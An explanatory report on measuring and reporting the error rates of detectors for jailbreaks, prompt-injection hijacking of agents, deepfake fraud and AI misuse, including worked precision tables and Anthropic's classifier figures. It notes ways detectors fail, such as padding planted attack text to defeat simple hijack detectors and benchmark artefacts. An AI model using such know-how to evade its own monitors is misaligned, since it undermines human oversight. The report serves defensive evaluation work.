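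The advice about cues comes from an experiment on length. The simple detectors had learned to use the short tool outputs typical of hijacked sessions as a cue. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's planted text cut the logistic regression's TPR from 77 to 3 percent and the recurrent network's from 68 percent to zero. The researchers did not check whether the longer attacks would still have hijacked an agent.

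Tehabsim and colleagues, who studied jailbreak detectors, ask for the source of the calibration data, the realized FPR on traffic similar to live traffic, and the TPR for each attack family under a strict limit on false alarms. They also want results for several reference sets and a check of what those sets contain. One reason is that the malicious examples MTK uses on Llama-2 accidentally included three prompts with formatting faults. Over 50 random draws of the reference set, the AUROC for the SAA family rose with the number of these prompts (a rank correlation of 0.83), and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC.

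Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, address a different problem, video and voice calls in which a fraudster impersonates someone. They count whole interactions and propose two main rates. The attack prevention rate is the share of attacks in which the victim never completes the harmful action, and the benign pass-through rate is the share of legitimate calls that go ahead without unnecessary interruption. They also ask for precision to be reported over a plausible range of base rates. In their example, a defence that prevents 90 percent of attacks and lets 99 percent of legitimate calls pass has a precision of 47.6 percent if 1 percent of calls are attacks, 8.3 percent if 0.1 percent are, and 0.9 percent if 0.01 percent are.

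| | Abbasi and colleagues | Tehabsim and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at stated base rates | Yes | Not requested | Yes, over a plausible range |
| False alarms | FPR for each kind of normal input | Realized FPR on live-like traffic | Pass-through rate adjusted to real traffic |
| What counts as success | Flagging a hijacked session | Flagging an attack prompt | Preventing the harmful action in time |
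| Role of AUROC | One measure among several | Secondary | Only for the part that recognises fake media |

The three sets of advice are compatible and differ mostly because the systems studied differ. The suggested numbers apply less well to other systems. For a system with two million inputs a day, the 1 percent budget that Tehabsim and colleagues call strict allows 20,000 false alarms a day, and base rates of 1 to 10 percent mean at least 20,000 anomalies. An operator who expects a few hundred anomalies a day needs figures for much lower rates.

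Counting prevented attacks also shows whether a detector prevents harm, which a TPR does not. Tehabsim and colleagues interpret their TPR only as the share of attack prompts detected, because few of the attacks may have produced anything dangerous. When they checked 40 model answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful information that someone could act on.

Some attacks fail without any defence, so Ho and colleagues recommend subtracting the failure rate in a control group from the prevention rate. If 60 percent of attacks fail without the defence because the victim refuses, and 90 percent fail with it, the defence has added 30 percentage points.

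Their precision example assumes that every attack the defence warns about is also prevented. Suppose the defence warns about 90 of 100 attacks in 100,000 calls, but victims ignore half of those warnings. Counting only the 45 prevented attacks as true positives gives a precision of 4.3 percent, although 8.3 percent of all warnings were correct. Reporting the TPR and the prevention rate separately is clearer. The framework is also still a proposal, without an experiment to show that its measures work in practice.

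Ho and colleagues also address buyers and standards bodies. They want a claim such as "99% accurate deepfake detection" to come with the test conditions, the operating point and the base rate. If that claim means both error rates are 1 percent, precision is 50 percent when 1 percent of calls are fake and 9 percent when 0.1 percent are. In biometrics, the FIDO Alliance's certification standard already sets error rates that manufacturers have to meet in testing.

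### Rates that Anthropic publishes for its own detectors

Unlike outside researchers, AI companies can measure how often a detector raises an alarm on real traffic. Anthropic has published several such figures, which differ in how readers can use them.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block conversations that seek help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so given sampling error alone, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

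*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, in which a linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model. The researchers ran this system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated 5.5 percent of traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries.

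From these two numbers a reader can compute the workload. Out of a million queries, 55,000 go to the second classifier and 500 end in a refusal, so the second stage clears about 99 percent of what it receives. The alarm rate also caps the FPR at about 0.05 percent. It does not give the precision, but it does limit it. Real alarms cannot outnumber anomalies, so with an alarm rate of q,

precision ≤ π / q

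If 1 query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get weapons information, at most 2 percent of the refusals are correct. At 1 in 10,000 the limit is 20 percent. To find the actual precision, someone would have to check a sample of the refused queries.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that people paid to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence of robustness, but one in 198,000 is not a miss rate, because an attack counted as serious only if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An attempt that got a single harmful answer past the system would not have counted.

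Their results table suggests that the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073 percent for their implementation of the older design to 0.05 percent. They compare the 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, which makes the reduction look like a factor of more than seven. The units may explain much of the difference, because the 2025 figure is per conversation and the 2026 figures are per query. If each query independently has a 0.073 percent chance of refusal, a conversation with five queries has a 0.36 percent chance of at least one.

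The same table shows how far the realized flag rate can be from the calibrated one. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older design and its first replacement to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the two systems flagged 0.073 and 0.038 percent. Both flagged less than intended, so the error favoured the operator, unlike in most of the jailbreak tests described earlier.

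A report that gives a detection rate should also give the base rate, because precision depends on both. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges after each response whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at an FPR of 1 percent. The precision for potentially harmful conversations is 7 percent if the stronger classifier flags 0.1 percent of all conversations, and 44 percent if it flags 1 percent.

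Both precisions measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If the stronger classifier catches only 80 percent of harmful conversations, the true TPR of self-assessment could be as low as 62 percent, if self-assessment misses everything the stronger classifier misses, or as high as 82 percent, if it catches everything the stronger classifier misses. Some apparent false alarms may also be correct detections, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

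| Published figure | Unit | What a reader can compute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 points more refusals | Conversation | Extra refusals per day | Share of refusals that were correct |
| 0.05% refused, 5.5% escalated | Query | Workload of both stages, upper limits on FPR and precision | Share of refusals that were correct |
| 78% caught at 1% FPR | Conversation | Precision relative to a stronger classifier | Errors of the stronger classifier |
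| 83% caught at 0.4% FPR (Claude Code's automatic check) | Action | Precision at any base rate | The base rate |

The last row, from the two-stage check of programming commands discussed earlier, is the most useful because it gives both error rates and the number of cases behind each. But the 83 percent is based on only 52 dangerous actions. All four figures come from one company, so they do not show what is usual in the industry.

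### A completed report

The following example is a full report for the Mahalanobis detector in a hypothetical deployment. The detector processes two million conversations a day, with an FPR of 0.1 percent and an average TPR of 58 percent.

| Item | Entry | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | One conversation, scored once when it ends | The base rate, TPR and FPR have to refer to the same unit |
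| Positive class | Anomalies, here unsafe conversations of kinds absent from the reference set; harmless ones in unfamiliar languages count as normal | This decides which alarms are false and what "FPR" means |
| Detector version | Layer, reference set and language model, each with a version number | A change in any of them changes the scores |
| Data sources | Reference: 50,000 safe conversations from September. Calibration and FPR test: 100,000 normal conversations each, drawn at random from two different weeks of live traffic. Anomalies: 600 attacks from three families | The reader can judge how closely the test resembles the traffic, and whether the sets overlap |
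| Threshold | The 100th-highest score in the calibration set, with no anomalies used | A threshold chosen on the test data makes the results look better than they are |
| Realized FPR | 100 false alarms in 100,000 conversations: 0.10% (95% interval 0.08–0.12%) | The target FPR is only an intention |
| TPR per family (200 attacks each) | Jailbreak suffixes 90% (85–94%), role-play 68% (61–74%), requests in Zulu 16% (11–22%) | The reader can reweight the families to match the expected attacks |
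| Precision and daily alarms | Next table | These show whether the alarms are worth reading |
| Review capacity | 2,500 alarms a day | An alarm nobody reads prevents nothing |
| Last recalibration | Threshold set on 9 November 2026, FPR checked on 16 November | Thresholds go out of date |

Because nobody knows the base rate, the report gives the results for a range:

| Base rate | Anomalies a day | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Anomalies missed |
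|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 12 | 2,000 | 0.6% | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 116 | 2,000 | 5.5% | 84 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,160 | 1,998 | 37% | 840 |

The number of false alarms is almost the same in every row, so the operator can plan for about 2,000 a day without knowing the base rate. Precision varies by a factor of about 60 across the rows. The uncertainty in the FPR has a much smaller effect, moving precision only between 4.5 and 6.7 percent in the middle row.

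The mix of attacks matters more than that interval does. The 58 percent is an average over three equally common attack families. If every anomaly were a request in Zulu, precision in the last row would fall from 37 to 14 percent, and the detector would miss 1,680 of the 2,000 anomalies. An operator with many Zulu-speaking users could not learn this from a report that gave only the average.

The share of anomalies that someone actually sees depends on review capacity as well as the TPR. In the first two rows, the team can read every alarm. The last row has 3,158 alarms, and if the team reads 2,500 of them chosen at random, it reads 79 percent, so the effective TPR is 0.79 × 58, or about 46 percent. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first should do better if those alarms are more often real. At two minutes per alarm, 2,500 alarms take 83 hours, or a day's work for about twelve people, which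 helps a reader judge whether the stated capacity is realistic.

A safety report should state the detector's version and the dates of its tests when the detector depends on a language model that another company hosts, because its performance can change between runs. Kim and colleagues tested automatic checkers for fabricated references. Claude Opus 4.7 had an FPR of 7.2 percent in their May 2026 run and 15.4 percent on the same benchmark in September, which they attribute to changes in the hosted service. With the September TPR of 90.6 percent and a base rate of 2 percent, those FPRs give precisions of 20 and 11 percent. The version should also include the wording of the prompt. In a smaller test with four wordings, changing only the prompt moved a model's FPR by 10 to 37 percentage points.

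If a detector sometimes gives no answer, the report should state how those cases were counted, because the choice can change the results a lot. The database checker that Kim and colleagues built reaches a verdict on 86 percent of references. Its TPR is 99.2 percent if the undecided references are left out and 82.0 percent if they are counted as genuine. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, the Claude version of AlignmentCheck declined to answer 174 times on AgentDojo. Their main results count each of these as an alarm, as the released software does. Leaving them out lowers the FPR from 3.8 to 2.8 percent.

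### When AUROC is enough

A researcher who only wants to know which of two methods is better might object that most of this is unnecessary, because base rates and review capacity depend on the deployment and readers can use AUROC to compare methods without them.

AUROC ranks two detectors correctly when one's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere, because that detector catches more anomalies at every FPR and so has higher precision at every base rate. Rankings can also be more stable than error rates. In the prompt-wording test by Kim and colleagues, the models' FPRs changed a lot, but their order hardly changed (an average rank correlation of 0.90). AUROC is a reasonable first filter for a researcher with twenty candidate detectors and no deployment in mind.

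But two AUROCs do not reveal whether the curves cross. For each language model that Tehabsim and colleagues used, the next table compares the detector with the highest average AUROC with the one that caught the most attacks at a 1 percent false-alarm budget:

| Model | Highest AUROC | Its TPR | Most attacks caught | Its TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Linear probe (0.950) | 36.3% | Linear probe (0.950) | 36.3% |
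| Llama-3 | MTK (0.962) | 17.4% | Linear probe (0.938) | 41.6% |
| Mistral | MTK (0.943) | 16.0% | Linear probe (0.881) | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | HiddenDetect (0.930) | 26.8% | MTK (0.912) | 36.9% |

Choosing by AUROC picks the best detector for this budget on only one of the four models. The Vicuna result is the least certain, because MTK's threshold flagged 2.0 percent of harmless test prompts and HiddenDetect's only 0.6 percent. On Llama-3 and Mistral, the two detectors had nearly equal FPRs, so threshold differences cannot explain the reversal. A paper that compares methods can address this with little extra work by adding the TPR at two or three low FPRs, or by plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes.

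The ranking of two detectors can also reverse on different data. On AgentDrift, the set of synthetic agent sessions, a detector based on words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.999, and AlignmentCheck with Llama had 0.856. On AgentDojo, the word-based detector had an AUROC of only 0.520, about chance, while AlignmentCheck had 0.930.

Abbasi and colleagues traced the word-based detector's success to AgentDrift's templates. Each category of session has its own template, and the detector had learned them. AgentDojo has a similar weakness. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6 percent of its hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a rule that looks for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. Measuring the TPR at a low FPR would not have exposed either problem, because the word-based detector did very well on that measure too. Finding them required a second benchmark and a check of which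 words carried the most weight.

AUROC is not enough to support a claim about deployment, even when it ranks the methods correctly, because it leaves out the threshold. The two versions of AlignmentCheck had almost the same AUROC but very different precisions. A paper that presents a new scoring method can leave the choice of threshold to its users, but a company that tells customers or regulators that a detector protects its system has already chosen a threshold and can report the error rates at that threshold.
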